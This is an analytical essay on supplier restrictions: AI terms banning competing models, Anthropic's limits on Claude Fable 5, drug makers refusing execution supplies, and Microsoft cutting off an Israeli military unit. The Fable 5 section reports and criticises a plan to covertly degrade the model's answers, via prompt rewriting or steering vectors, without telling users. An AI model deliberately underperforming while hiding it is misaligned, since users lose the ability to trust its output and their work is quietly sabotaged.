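Anthropic forbids commercial customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without its express approval. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids customers to use a model's output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", with certain exceptions. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), developers may not use Google's services "to develop models that compete with the Services". Google's older *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) prohibited using its services to develop any machine learning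 model, competing or not.

Meta's licence for Llama 4 screens out rivals with more than 700 million monthly users, whatever they plan to build.

Anthropic's clause is the broadest of the three because it covers products as well as models. Anthropic now sells Claude Security, so a start-up that sells a code scanner built on Claude could in principle breach the clause.

None of the three clauses defines "competing", though Google names the services it has in mind, its Gemini API and AI Studio. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives examples of what customers may train on Claude's answers, such as tools that classify, summarise or search text, and what they may not, such as general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. The page also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is confusing because classifiers are usually trained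 that way. A shop that wants to sort its reviews, for example, would have Claude label a few thousand and train a small model on the labels. Anthropic presumably means targets for competing models, but a cautious lawyer might advise the shop to ask Anthropic first.

OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older version of its contract, listed two exceptions. Customers could use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models (train them further for a particular task). They could also build models that classify or organise data, as long as they did not distribute or sell those models.

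### Protecting investment and preventing harm

On its help page, Anthropic gives two reasons for its ban. The first is that models trained on Claude's answers may lack Claude's safety controls, and Anthropic cannot see how people use them. The second is that customers who train a competitor are using Anthropic's "infrastructure and investment" against it. Both concerns are real, since copying a model's answers does not copy the filters around it, which are separate software, and a company has less reason to spend heavily on a model that rivals can cheaply imitate.

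The safety and commercial reasons sometimes support different rules, and the terms then mostly follow the commercial one. Suppose a rival trained a chatbot on Claude's answers and gave it better safeguards than Claude has. The safety reason would largely disappear, but the ban would still apply. Yet a customer is free to train a narrow tool for sorting complaints with no safeguards at all. OpenAI's older exception for classifiers is the clearest example, because selling a classifier does not make it more dangerous.

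None of the three clauses exempts safety research. A university group might want to train a small chatbot on Claude's answers to study how one model's faults pass to another. The group would need Anthropic's written permission, even though it has nothing to sell. A rule written mainly for safety would probably exempt such work. It would also bind the seller's business partners, whereas Anthropic can approve any exception, and its terms set no criteria for doing so.

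Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 adds a safety argument. It considers the risk that Claude might undermine research inside another company that trains frontier models, where Anthropic has much less ability to monitor it, and says Anthropic's ban on this use helps limit that risk. The argument is reasonable, but it supports keeping Claude out of a few large laboratories and has little to do with a start-up's chatbot.

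The clauses are mainly commercial, with some safety benefit at the frontier, which is a reasonable basis for a contract term. Anthropic got into trouble when it enforced the ban through the model and described this as a safeguard.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. They sent distillation attempts and requests about hacking and biology to Opus 4.8, and the user was notified. If a user asked for help with building frontier models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic wrote in the original system card, which Willison (2026) and Lambert both quoted, that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

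Anthropic said its methods for applying these limits could include changing the user's prompt before the model processed it, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction using steering vectors, or adjusting a small number of the model's parameters. The limits targeted software for the first and largest stage of training, systems that spread training over many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

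Anthropic disclosed the policy but planned to hide each use of it. The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page document, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Even a customer who had read the passage could not tell whether a poor answer meant the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it.

Lambert made the main criticism on the day of the release. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to block requests about hacking and biology, and thought that doing so openly was consistent. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without the user being told "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research, as it had for its other concerns. The difference made him think this measure was more about protecting Anthropic's lead. He could no longer trust the best model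 available in his own field. He also believed researchers outside the few leading companies help to keep AI safe.

Goldman (2026) collected other reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, who had defended Anthropic against the Pentagon, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its own best model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, suggested that the limits would hold back AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. His claim seems exaggerated, given the narrow list of targets, though a classifier can catch more than its designers intend.

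Anthropic ended the secrecy within about a day. It told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and said it would make the limits visible. On 11 June it revised the system card. Now, when the classifier detects frontier development work in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers and Anthropic tells the user which model it was. For developers who connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic blocks the request by default and gives the category of reason. Lambert praised the quick change but thought it did not fully restore trust.

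In the revised system card, Anthropic also confirms that it launched the first version of the safeguards before replacing it. It writes that this version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", and that early prototypes had caused repeated failures of reasoning. The 0.03 percent figure was an estimate, and it remains unclear how many customers received weakened answers in those two days or how much worse the answers were.

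Anthropic kept the restriction itself. It says it worries that Claude could speed up other developers who build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it admits it is uncertain how severe that danger is. It had published the same concern in a risk report in February, well before the controversy, which is some evidence that it was sincere. But Anthropic does not exempt developers whose safeguards match its own, and it labels the measures "competitive use safeguards" in a heading in the system card.

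Howard's objection is the hardest to answer. If faster progress is dangerous, Anthropic's own research adds to the danger. Anthropic could reply that the world is safer if the most careful developer stays ahead. On that view, its safety and commercial interests coincide, but a rival has no reason to take Anthropic's word that it is the most careful.

The secrecy had a plausible purpose, because a rival who sees a block can reword the request, while one who gets a subtly bad answer may waste weeks. But the same reasoning applies to hackers and distillers, whom Anthropic chose to notify. The secrecy also conflicts with the system card, which lists as a risk that Claude might undermine research at other developers. The hidden limits had Claude do a mild version of that on purpose.

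### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Anthropic wrote that enforcing its ban through safeguards avoids helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". A lawsuit might not stop those actors. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argued that many of the conditions developers attach to their models are probably unenforceable. They found that developers had suspended some accounts for breaking such terms, but that none had sued for damages or a court order to stop the violations.

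Henderson and Lemley's argument begins with copyright. A copyright owner can license a work on conditions and sue anyone who copies it in breach of them. But AI companies probably have no copyright in what their models write, and most do not claim any. Anthropic and OpenAI both assign to the customer whatever rights they have in the outputs. Copyright in the model's weights is also doubtful, because a court could regard them as purely functional, more like a procedure than a piece of writing. If nobody holds a copyright, it is unclear what the developer is licensing. Henderson and Lemley compare the developer to a dictionary publisher trying to control how readers use a word they looked up.

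A developer could instead sue for breach of contract, since people can make promises about things that nobody owns. That claim may fail because of preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is state law, while Congress decides what copyright protects and what people are free to copy. A contract that in effect creates a new copyright in unprotected text may therefore conflict with federal law, and federal courts in different parts of the country disagree about when it does.

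A contract also generally binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts Claude's answers on a public website and another company trains a model on them, that company may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. A copyright owner could sue that company, but Anthropic might have no claim against it. Henderson and Lemley found that other federal laws, such as those against hacking and breaking digital locks, offer only limited help.

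They expect courts to be even less willing to enforce bans on competition than bans on misuse. A term against disinformation protects people outside the contract, whereas a term against competing models mostly protects the developer and may leave the public with fewer products. They also note that developers trained their models on other people's content, generally without permission, and now want to stop others from doing the same to them.

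The lack of lawsuits may be a sign that developers doubt their own terms, as Henderson and Lemley infer, but there are other explanations. An American judgment might be hard to collect in China, and a developer that defends its own training on other people's books may not want to argue in court that training on someone else's text is wrong. Anthropic's complaint against the three Chinese companies might also be stronger than an ordinary case, because lying to open 24,000 accounts is wrong regardless of who owns the answers.

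Even if Anthropic won a lawsuit against a customer for building competing AI, its contract could limit the damages. The commercial terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at a year's fees, as far as the law allows, with no exception for a customer who builds a competitor. Anthropic could still ask a court to order the customer to stop. OpenAI's agreement is tougher, since a customer who breaks its list of restrictions can owe lost profits, and the liability cap does not apply to wilful misconduct.

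A developer can close an account or block a request without going to court, so a term can matter even if no judge would enforce it. Cautious customers will obey it anyway, so it is most effective against the people who worry Anthropic least, such as an honest university group that asks for permission or gives up. It does not stop a laboratory that is willing to use fake accounts.

Henderson and Lemley think there are good reasons to leave many of these terms unenforceable. In their view, the terms discourage honest research, restrict competition and give developers something close to copyright where none should exist. They want legislatures to decide which uses of AI are bad and restrict them by statute. They are wary of laws such as California's AI Transparency Act, which requires models to come with certain responsible-use terms, because such laws rely on private contracts that no court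 has tested.

They concede that developers would lose one of their few tools against misuse. Technical safeguards often fail, and some misuse is nearly impossible to filter, because a fraudulent email can look exactly like an honest one. Losing the terms against fraud or disinformation would therefore be serious. Losing the bans on competing models would matter much less, because the public interest there is in whether the new model is safe. A statute could address that directly by requiring safeguards on every sufficiently powerful model, whether or not it was trained on Claude's answers.

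### Notice, exceptions and other suppliers

A rival can accept that Anthropic won't help it copy Claude, because it would want the same protection for its own model. It has less reason to accept a ban on competing with any product Anthropic sells. A start-up can read the clause before signing, but it cannot know what Anthropic will sell next year. Publishing this rule in advance therefore helps less than publishing a rule against malware, because what counts as malware changes little from year to year.

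Customers could not tell when Anthropic was applying the hidden limits in Fable 5, so they could not appeal. With the visible version, a researcher can at least see what happened, but neither of the two verification programmes named in Anthropic's usage policy is meant for researchers studying how to train language models. A customer who thinks Anthropic has misread the word "competing" can go to arbitration, but the arbitrator would have no definition to work from.

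It is hard to tell whether Anthropic treats rivals evenly. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which all develop AI models, got early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic describes the limits on frontier development as safeguards on Fable 5, and says that Mythos 5 has the "relevant safeguards lifted" for trusted partners. If the lifted safeguards include these limits, some of Anthropic's largest potential rivals have more freedom than a university laboratory, though the contract would still bind them. If only the safeguards on hacking and biology are lifted, the rule treats rivals more evenly than it appears to. Anthropic could settle this by publishing which limits apply to its partners.

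Anthropic defends the ban on its help page as "standard practice across the industry". That makes the ban worse for a company that wants to build a general-purpose chatbot, because OpenAI and Google will turn it away too. The three companies may well have written their terms independently, but that makes little difference to the customer.

Open-weight models are the main alternative. Lambert noted that Nvidia had released one, Nemotron 3 Ultra, the week before Fable 5. He expected Anthropic's conduct to strengthen support for models that researchers can modify and control. A researcher who only wants help with training software can more easily use Opus, which will answer many of the requests that Fable 5 refuses.

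## Drug makers that refuse to supply executions

Since 2011, drug makers have tried to stop American prisons from using their medicines to execute people. This is the closest precedent for Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude, because in both cases the use is legal, the customer is a government, and the seller objects to one use of a product it readily sells for others.

Most states that execute by lethal injection have used one drug to make the prisoner unconscious, then one to paralyse the muscles and one to stop the heart. A few give a single large dose of a sedative. Hospitals give patients the same drugs, so prisons used to buy them from the same suppliers.

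### Hospira, Lundbeck and Pfizer

Hospira was the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. According to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011), 34 of the 35 states with lethal injection used it. Hospira had paused production and planned to restart it in Italy, but the Italian authorities would not allow exports that might be used in executions. They wanted Hospira to control the drug "all the way to the ultimate end user", according to a company statement quoted in DrBicuspid's *Politics prompt permanent end to U.S. Pentothal production* (2011). Hospira consulted its wholesalers, concluded that it could not promise this, and permanently stopped making the drug in January 2011.

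Italy was therefore as responsible for the refusal as Hospira, and the refusal affected patients as well as prisons. The American Society of Anesthesiologists complained that thiopental was still a first-choice anaesthetic in many cases, according to AORN's *Anesthesiologists "Extremely Troubled" by Sodium Thiopental Shortage*.

States began switching to pentobarbital, which the Danish company Lundbeck sold as Nembutal for emergency treatment of epilepsy. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Lundbeck wrote to officials in 16 states asking them not to use the drug in executions, and that they ignored the request. Nembutal brought in less than 1 percent of Lundbeck's sales, so the company could easily have withdrawn it. Lundbeck kept selling it because patients needed it, but changed how it distributed the drug in mid-2011. When it later sold the product to Akorn, it got Akorn to promise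 to keep the drug out of executions.

Pfizer bought Hospira in 2015 and announced controls in May 2016 to keep seven drugs from being used in executions. More than 20 American and European drug makers had already blocked that use of their drugs, according to GBH's *Pfizer to stop selling drugs for use in lethal injections* (2016). After Pfizer's decision, every company with federal approval to make a drug that prisons might use in executions had prohibited that use. By November 2017, Pfizer had expanded its list to thirteen drugs and was asking states to return their stock for a full refund (Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections*, 2017).

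### How a distribution control works

A drug maker normally sells to wholesalers, who resell to hospitals and pharmacies, so it may never learn who the final buyer was. For pentobarbital, Lundbeck replaced this with a "drop-ship" system, in which a single specialty pharmacy sent the drug straight to the buyer. *Lundbeck overhauls pentobarbital distribution program to restrict misuse* (2011), published by Nessuno tocchi Caino, an Italian group that opposes the death penalty, describes the steps. Lundbeck reviewed every order before shipment and rejected those from prisons in states that were carrying out executions. Other buyers had to sign a form before they received the drug, promising that it was for their own use, that they would not pass it on without Lundbeck's written permission, and that they would not make it available for capital punishment.

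Pfizer set lighter restrictions. It still sold through wholesalers, but only a selected group that agreed not to resell the seven drugs to prisons for lethal injections. Government buyers had to certify that they would use the drugs only for prescribed patient care. Pfizer (2016) also promised to monitor distribution and act when it found a breach.

Reviewing orders is the strongest part of the system because the company can stop a drug before it leaves the warehouse. Once a hospital or wholesaler has the drug, the company can rely only on the buyer's promise. Lundbeck admitted that it could not guarantee the system would work, since it had never sold directly to prisons. Dan Steiber, editor of a trade magazine, told Pharmaceutical Processing World that the system protected Lundbeck by letting it prove that it had done everything it could.

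Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were only a promise, with no equivalent of a rejected order. The licence for an open-weight model is weaker still, because anyone can copy the model and pass it on. Drugs are easier to control because they get used up or expire, and the prison then has to find a seller again. Executions are also public, unlike most uses of an AI model, so a drug maker that knows which drugs a state plans to use can look for the distributor that sold them.

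### The companies' reasons

Pfizer said that it makes its products "to enhance and save the lives of the patients we serve" and strongly objected to their use in executions. Lundbeck called that use a "distressing misuse". Their main objection was to taking part, which is easy to understand from companies whose business is treating the sick.

They also had a commercial reason. Drug makers that sued Nevada argued that a link with executions would harm their reputations, and the judge agreed that they could lose sales, investors and recruits. A company can have this concern without opposing the death penalty. Fresenius Kabi, a German company that sued Nebraska, took no position on capital punishment.

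Outside pressure also contributed to the refusals. Lundbeck consulted human rights groups before changing its distribution, and one of them, Reprieve, later gave it an award. This helps explain why defenders of the death penalty saw the companies' refusals as part of a political campaign, though it doesn't make Lundbeck's objection insincere.

### Whether the companies are overruling voters

Justice Samuel Alito made the best-known version of that complaint in April 2015, when the Supreme Court heard *Glossip v. Gross*. Oklahoma prisoners argued that midazolam, a sedative the state had adopted, might not keep them from feeling severe pain. The Marshall Project's *A Death Penalty Case, or Just Bullying?* (2015) reprints the exchange. Alito said opponents of the death penalty were free to persuade legislatures to abolish it or ask the court to overrule it. He asked whether, until they succeeded,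 judges should tolerate "a guerilla war against the death penalty" that made painless drugs impossible to obtain. Justice Antonin Scalia added that states were using midazolam only because activists had pressed manufacturers to withhold two better drugs.

Robin Konrad, the prisoners' lawyer, replied that the court had to decide whether Oklahoma's chosen method was constitutional, and that the availability of other drugs was irrelevant. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that states had other ways to execute people, including the firing squad, and did not see why it mattered that one drug was unavailable.

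Alito was talking about activists and what courts should do, not about whether a company may decline to sell. His remark still contains a fair criticism of the refusals, which is that people who had failed to change the law were getting some of what they wanted from suppliers whom voters could not remove. But a law that permits prison officials to carry out executions does not require a Danish company to supply the drugs, just as a law permitting a military operation does not require Anthropic to assist with it.

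Scalia's point about pain is harder to answer. The court ruled for Oklahoma that June, five to four, partly because the prisoners had not identified a better method that the state could obtain. The drugs they would most naturally have named were ones the state could no longer get, because the companies refused to supply them. Oklahoma was responsible for going ahead with midazolam, but the companies could foresee that some states would use a worse drug rather than give up executions.

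The democratic objection was strongest in Nebraska, where the legislature abolished the death penalty in 2015 and voters restored it in a referendum the next year. In 2018, Fresenius Kabi tried to stop the state from using two of its drugs. ABA Journal's *First execution using fentanyl carried out after 8th Circuit rejects appeal* (2018) reports that the federal judge Richard Kopf wrote that "the people of Nebraska have spoken" and that delay would amount to nullifying the state's law. Fresenius Kabi was asking for its own products back, and Kopf's argument would work better against a company that tried to ban executions. But two of the four drugs were close to expiry and no substitute was available, so returning the products might have had much the same practical effect as a ban.

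### McKesson in Arkansas

The companies went to court when states got the drugs anyway. In April 2017 Arkansas was preparing a series of executions with vecuronium bromide, a paralysing drug that Pfizer makes and the distributor McKesson had sold to the state's prison department. McKesson (2017) alleged that the department had bought it by pretending that its health facility needed it for medical purposes. McKesson said it asked for the drug back, was promised its return, and paid a full refund, but the department kept the drug.

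Arkansas's lawyers answered that McKesson had "made a mistake but cannot unwind the transaction", the Press Herald reported. The attorney general also argued that blocking the drug would in effect halt the executions.

A trial judge sided with McKesson on 19 April and barred the state from using the drug. The Arkansas Supreme Court suspended her order the next day, and the state used the drug in four executions that month, according to UALR Public Radio (2017). In July the trial judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit, but by the following spring the remaining vecuronium had expired, so a decision would no longer have any effect. Both sides asked the Arkansas Supreme Court to dismiss the case as moot, and it did, so no court ever decided whether Arkansas had deceived McKesson. Justice Womack (2018), in *State of Arkansas v. McKesson Medical-Surgical, Inc*, agreed with the dismissal but criticised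 the trial judge for ruling on the drug before deciding whether the case belonged in her county.

### Alvogen in Nevada

Alvogen, which makes a generic version of midazolam, did better in Nevada. It sued in July 2018, the day before the state planned to execute Scott Dozier, who had given up his appeals and wanted to die. Alvogen claimed that prison officials had defrauded its distributor, Cardinal Health, by hiding what they wanted the drug for, and that they had it shipped to a state office several hundred miles from the prison. Two other manufacturers, Hikma and Sandoz, made similar claims about their drugs.

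In September Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez barred Nevada from using Alvogen's midazolam while the case continued. According to a summary by the Death Penalty Information Center, which collects data on capital punishment and criticises how states apply it, she found that officials knew Alvogen objected to the drug's use in executions and had controls to prevent it. The prison pharmacy director had offered to order more before the press found out and the supplier cut her off. Nevada was therefore not a "good faith purchaser", the legal term for a buyer who pays without knowing of anything wrong with the sale.

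Gonzalez did not give Hikma and Sandoz such an order, although she was "disturbed" by how Nevada had acquired their drugs and thought using them would damage both companies' reputations. Alvogen's contract with Cardinal Health prohibited sales for lethal injection, but Hikma and Sandoz had not shown that they had sales controls with Cardinal Health when Nevada bought the drugs.

Nevada appealed, but Dozier killed himself and the state had no other execution scheduled. The Nevada Supreme Court cancelled the order as moot in *State Vs. Alvogen, Inc* (2019), without deciding who was right. Nevada eventually returned the expired drugs for a refund.

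### What a seller can control after the sale

These cases give manufacturers some support, but none produced a final ruling that a manufacturer may control how a buyer uses its drug. Someone who buys goods honestly can normally use them in any lawful way. The manufacturer has a stronger case if the buyer lied or knew that the distributor had no right to make the sale. Gonzalez's ruling suggests that a public objection alone is not enough, and that a company should write the restriction into its contract with each distributor.

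Fresenius Kabi had done so and still lost. It sued a week before Nebraska was due to execute Carey Dean Moore, claiming that the state must have obtained its drugs in breach of the company's distribution contracts. Nebraska would not name its supplier. Judge Kopf saw no sign that the state had misrepresented anything, and he considered the harm to the company's reputation too speculative. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit upheld his decision in *Fresenius Kabi USA, LLC v. State of Nebraska* (2018), and Nebraska executed Moore the next day. Kopf and Gonzalez had disagreed about essentially the same kind of harm within two months. The more important difference between the cases was that Nevada's conduct had come to light, while Nebraska's secrecy left Fresenius Kabi with little evidence.

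An AI developer has a better legal position than these companies because it usually sells access under a contract with the customer. If the Pentagon had used Claude for something its contract prohibited, Anthropic could have claimed a breach without arguing about who owned the product. But it would have had the same difficulty as Fresenius Kabi in finding out what happened.

### How states got round the refusals

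Some states first tried to buy execution drugs abroad. Nebraska bought thiopental in 2011 from Harris Pharma, an Indian distributor that had told the Swiss manufacturer the drug was going to Africa for medical use. The state tried to import drugs from Harris again in 2015, but FedEx would not bring them into the country without clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Drugmaker Sues Nebraska as 15 Death Penalty States Oppose Ruling* (2018) says Nebraska never got back the $54,000 it had paid.

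Other states turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and do not need FDA approval for each product. Texas and several other states have used compounded pentobarbital. Pfizer's ban therefore made little difference to states that used a single drug, according to Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States* (2016). Pharmacists who supply prisons can expect protests and disapproval from professional associations, so states have promised them secrecy.

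Secrecy laws and policies stop manufacturers from tracing their drugs and the public from checking the drugs' quality. MPR News' *Nebraska carries out 1st execution using fentanyl* (2018) reported that before Moore's execution, Nebraska approached at least forty suppliers and six other states until one pharmacy, which the state did not name, agreed to sell. Laura Porter, who directs a coalition against the death penalty, told AFP that it is very difficult to learn anything about a state's drugs or staff until something has gone wrong.

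States also adopted methods that need no drugs. Tennessee authorised the electric chair as a fallback in 2014, and in 2015 Utah approved the firing squad and Oklahoma approved nitrogen gas, according to the Associated Press article *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* (2016). Alabama carried out the first nitrogen execution in January 2024.

### What happened to executions

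The refusals delayed executions, and some prisoners lived years longer as a result. South Carolina, Utah and Indiana carried out no executions for more than a decade because they could not get drugs, and resumed only in 2024. Federal executions stopped for eight years for the same reason, as the D.C. Circuit (2020) noted, until the Justice Department adopted a protocol that used only pentobarbital.

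But states carried out 47 executions in 2025, up from 25 the year before. Amnesty International calls this the highest total since 2009, so it is higher than in any year since Hospira left the market. AFP's *Lethal injection, nitrogen, firing squads* (2026) counts 39 by lethal injection, five by nitrogen and three by firing squad. So 83 percent used the method for which the drug makers had tried to stop supplying drugs. Florida, one of the states that Pfizer's ban was expected to affect, accounted for 19 of the 47 and almost all of the increase.

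States relied on lethal injection again in 2026, partly because of legal problems with nitrogen. In June, a federal appeals court sent a challenge to Alabama's nitrogen method back for further study (Boone, *What to know about the evolution of execution methods in the US*, 2026). When Alabama could not go ahead with the nitrogen execution at issue, it asked within hours to use lethal injection instead (CBS News, *Alabama seeks lethal injection execution for death row inmate*, 2026). In August, Tennessee, Oklahoma and Alabama each executed a man by injection on the same day, which had last happened in 2010 (Duggins, *Alabama follows Tennessee and Oklahoma in executing inmates with lethal injections*, 2026).

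Around the start of October, Christa Pike survived a lethal injection in Tennessee. A month later, Indiana executed Jeffrey Weisheit, although his lawyers and some state lawmakers had asked the governor to wait over concerns about the drug supplier (Death Penalty Information Center, *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers*, 2026).

The drug makers therefore changed when and how executions happened much more than they changed death penalty policy. There is little reason to credit them with the fall in public support for the death penalty to 52 percent, a 50-year low in Gallup's polling. If their aim was to end executions, they largely failed. Their stated aim was to keep their own products out of executions, and secrecy makes it impossible to know how far they succeeded. Anthropic's limits can be judged in the same two ways. They did not stop the Pentagon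 from finding another supplier, but Anthropic was no longer taking part once the Pentagon stopped using Claude.

### How the drug controls compare with AI restrictions

A prison official can accept the drug makers' reason without agreeing with it. Pfizer claimed no authority to decide how states should punish murder, whereas Amodei's case for the surveillance limit depended partly on a view of what the government should be allowed to do. Pfizer also published its conditions and the list of drugs they covered. Lundbeck notified the states in writing first.

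Pfizer's rule was more precise than Lundbeck's. A prison doctor could still get Pfizer's drugs by certifying that they were for patients. Lundbeck rejected orders from any prison in a state that was carrying out executions, so it would apparently have refused a prison clinic that needed the drug to treat seizures. Like Anthropic's ownership rule, Lundbeck's rule was easy to apply but excluded some harmless buyers.

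Neither company offered outside review of a refusal, so a state that wanted to buy had nowhere to appeal. Judges examined the controls only because manufacturers and distributors sued to enforce them. After 2016, no FDA-approved manufacturer would knowingly sell to states for executions. Their alternatives were poor, but they still had compounding pharmacies and other execution methods.

The comparison with AI fails here because a pharmacist can mix pentobarbital, but no agency can quickly build its own frontier model. If every leading developer refused the same government use, the government might have no good substitute for months or longer. Acting together, the developers would have more power than the drug makers ever had, and would need a stronger justification for using it. Delay is also more dangerous in defence, because an army under attack cannot wait for a new supplier, whereas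 South Carolina waited more than ten years for execution drugs without putting its security at risk.

Drug makers can also say that their products are meant to heal, so using them to execute people obviously goes against their purpose. A general-purpose model has no such purpose, and Anthropic was already selling Claude for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, so it had to explain why it objected to these two uses after accepting many others.

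Anthropic's case is stronger than the drug makers' in one respect. A prisoner facing execution has had a trial, a lawyer and usually many years of appeals, while someone whose movements the government reconstructs from purchased data has had none of these. A supplier's limit may be one of the few protections that person has.

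## Microsoft and Starlink: limiting what armies and police may do with a service

A company that sells cloud computing or satellite internet runs the service for as long as the customer uses it, whereas a drug maker loses most of its control once a shipment leaves the warehouse. The service company can therefore cut a customer off at any time. Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit in September 2025, about seven weeks after a press investigation, and cited its terms of service. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its Starlink satellite network, decided in 2022 where Ukrainian forces would have a connection while they were fighting.

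### Facial recognition and American police

In June 2020 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company would not sell facial recognition to police departments in the United States until a national law "grounded in human rights" governed it. IBM and Amazon had just made similar announcements, though Amazon's pause was for only a year (Vanian, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, 2020). Smith said Microsoft was not supplying the software to any American police department at the time (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020), so the pledge affected only possible future sales.

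Smith justified Microsoft's own limit by citing the lack of a law, as Amodei later did for surveillance. It was clearer when Smith's limit would end, although Microsoft would still have to judge whether a new law respected human rights enough.

Microsoft later wrote the pledge into its terms. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition* describes a May 2024 change to the code of conduct for Azure OpenAI, a service for building applications on OpenAI's models. Microsoft at first mistakenly left out the words "for facial recognition purposes", so the change seemed to ban American police from using the service at all. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code for AI services prohibits facial recognition by or for "a state or local police department in the United States", which leaves out federal agencies. A separate clause bars police anywhere in the world from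 using body cameras and other mobile cameras to identify people in real time. Police departments can read these terms before buying the service.

### The phone calls stored in the Netherlands

Microsoft's dispute with Israel concerned a service that Israel's defence ministry already used. In May 2025, after an internal review and inquiries by an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the ministry had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken Microsoft's terms of service. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or what the ministry did in other companies' clouds.

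On 6 August the Guardian, working with the Israeli magazine +972, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) summarises the investigation. The unit had concluded that its own servers could not hold the calls of a whole population. By July 2025, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped identify bombing targets, according to Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025).

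Nine days after the article, Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Smith told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit in the ministry. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that Microsoft declared the review complete on 4 June 2026, with its factual findings unchanged.

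### The rule Microsoft cited

Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. But the acceptable use policy in the February 2025 version of its *For Online Services* does not mention surveillance. It forbids customers to break the law or "to violate the rights of others". Microsoft's code for AI services does ban ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of a person without valid consent, but it does not cover ordinary storage, where the unit kept the calls.

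So Microsoft had a fairly clear rule for part of what it disabled and a very general one for the rest. Recording a population's phone calls plausibly violates people's rights, but the ministry could have replied that Israeli law allowed the recordings and that nobody had told it how Microsoft interpreted the clause.

Microsoft has had a good opportunity to fix this. In June 2026 it promised periodic reviews of its acceptable use policies, and 11 days later it revised the main one, according to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026). *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, compares the old and new wording and finds new bans on scraping data, reverse engineering and getting round technical limits. All three protect Microsoft's own products. Neither document mentions a new clause on surveillance.

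### Investigating without reading the files

Microsoft had also promised not to read its customers' data. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had instead examined the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. These records supported "elements of" the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

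Billing records can show that a customer stores an enormous amount of data in one country, but not that the files are recordings of phone calls. Internal messages might show more if Microsoft's staff discussed the project, but the company has not published any. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

Microsoft was right not to open the army's files. If it searched an army's data for breaches of its terms, hospitals and banks would wonder when it might search theirs. Without such searches, though, Microsoft may learn of a serious breach only when someone leaks it. Its first review found no evidence of a breach, but three months later reporters did.

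Microsoft disabled only certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company still provides the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services such as translation, and helps protect Israel from cyberattacks. An Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek noted that the Israeli military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them.

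### Critics who thought Microsoft went too far

*Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an op-ed on the website of the Israel Democracy Institute, a Jerusalem think tank, described the surveillance as a counterterrorism measure and warned that the battlefield and the home front could be affected next. The worry is reasonable even if losing Azure did the unit little harm, because an army that relies on foreign companies has to plan for the next refusal.

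A Microsoft shareholder argued in Ynetnews' *Microsoft pulls the plug on Israel—and shoots itself in the foot* that the company had singled Israel out. The shareholder wrote that Microsoft had restricted services in Russia only where sanctions required it, and had taken no publicly known comparable step in China. Ynetnews' *Microsoft's ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* said that other companies might follow Microsoft's example, although competitors might welcome the business.

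Berger, a legal scholar and former West Bank correspondent, was more sympathetic. He argued that courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies in wartime, which can leave a supplier as one of the few outside checks. But he was unsure where Microsoft would stop. He asked whether, if it objects to the surveillance programme itself and not just to hosting it, it should also worry about the government's use of Word, Excel and Windows. He wanted companies to publish clear policies before such cases arise.

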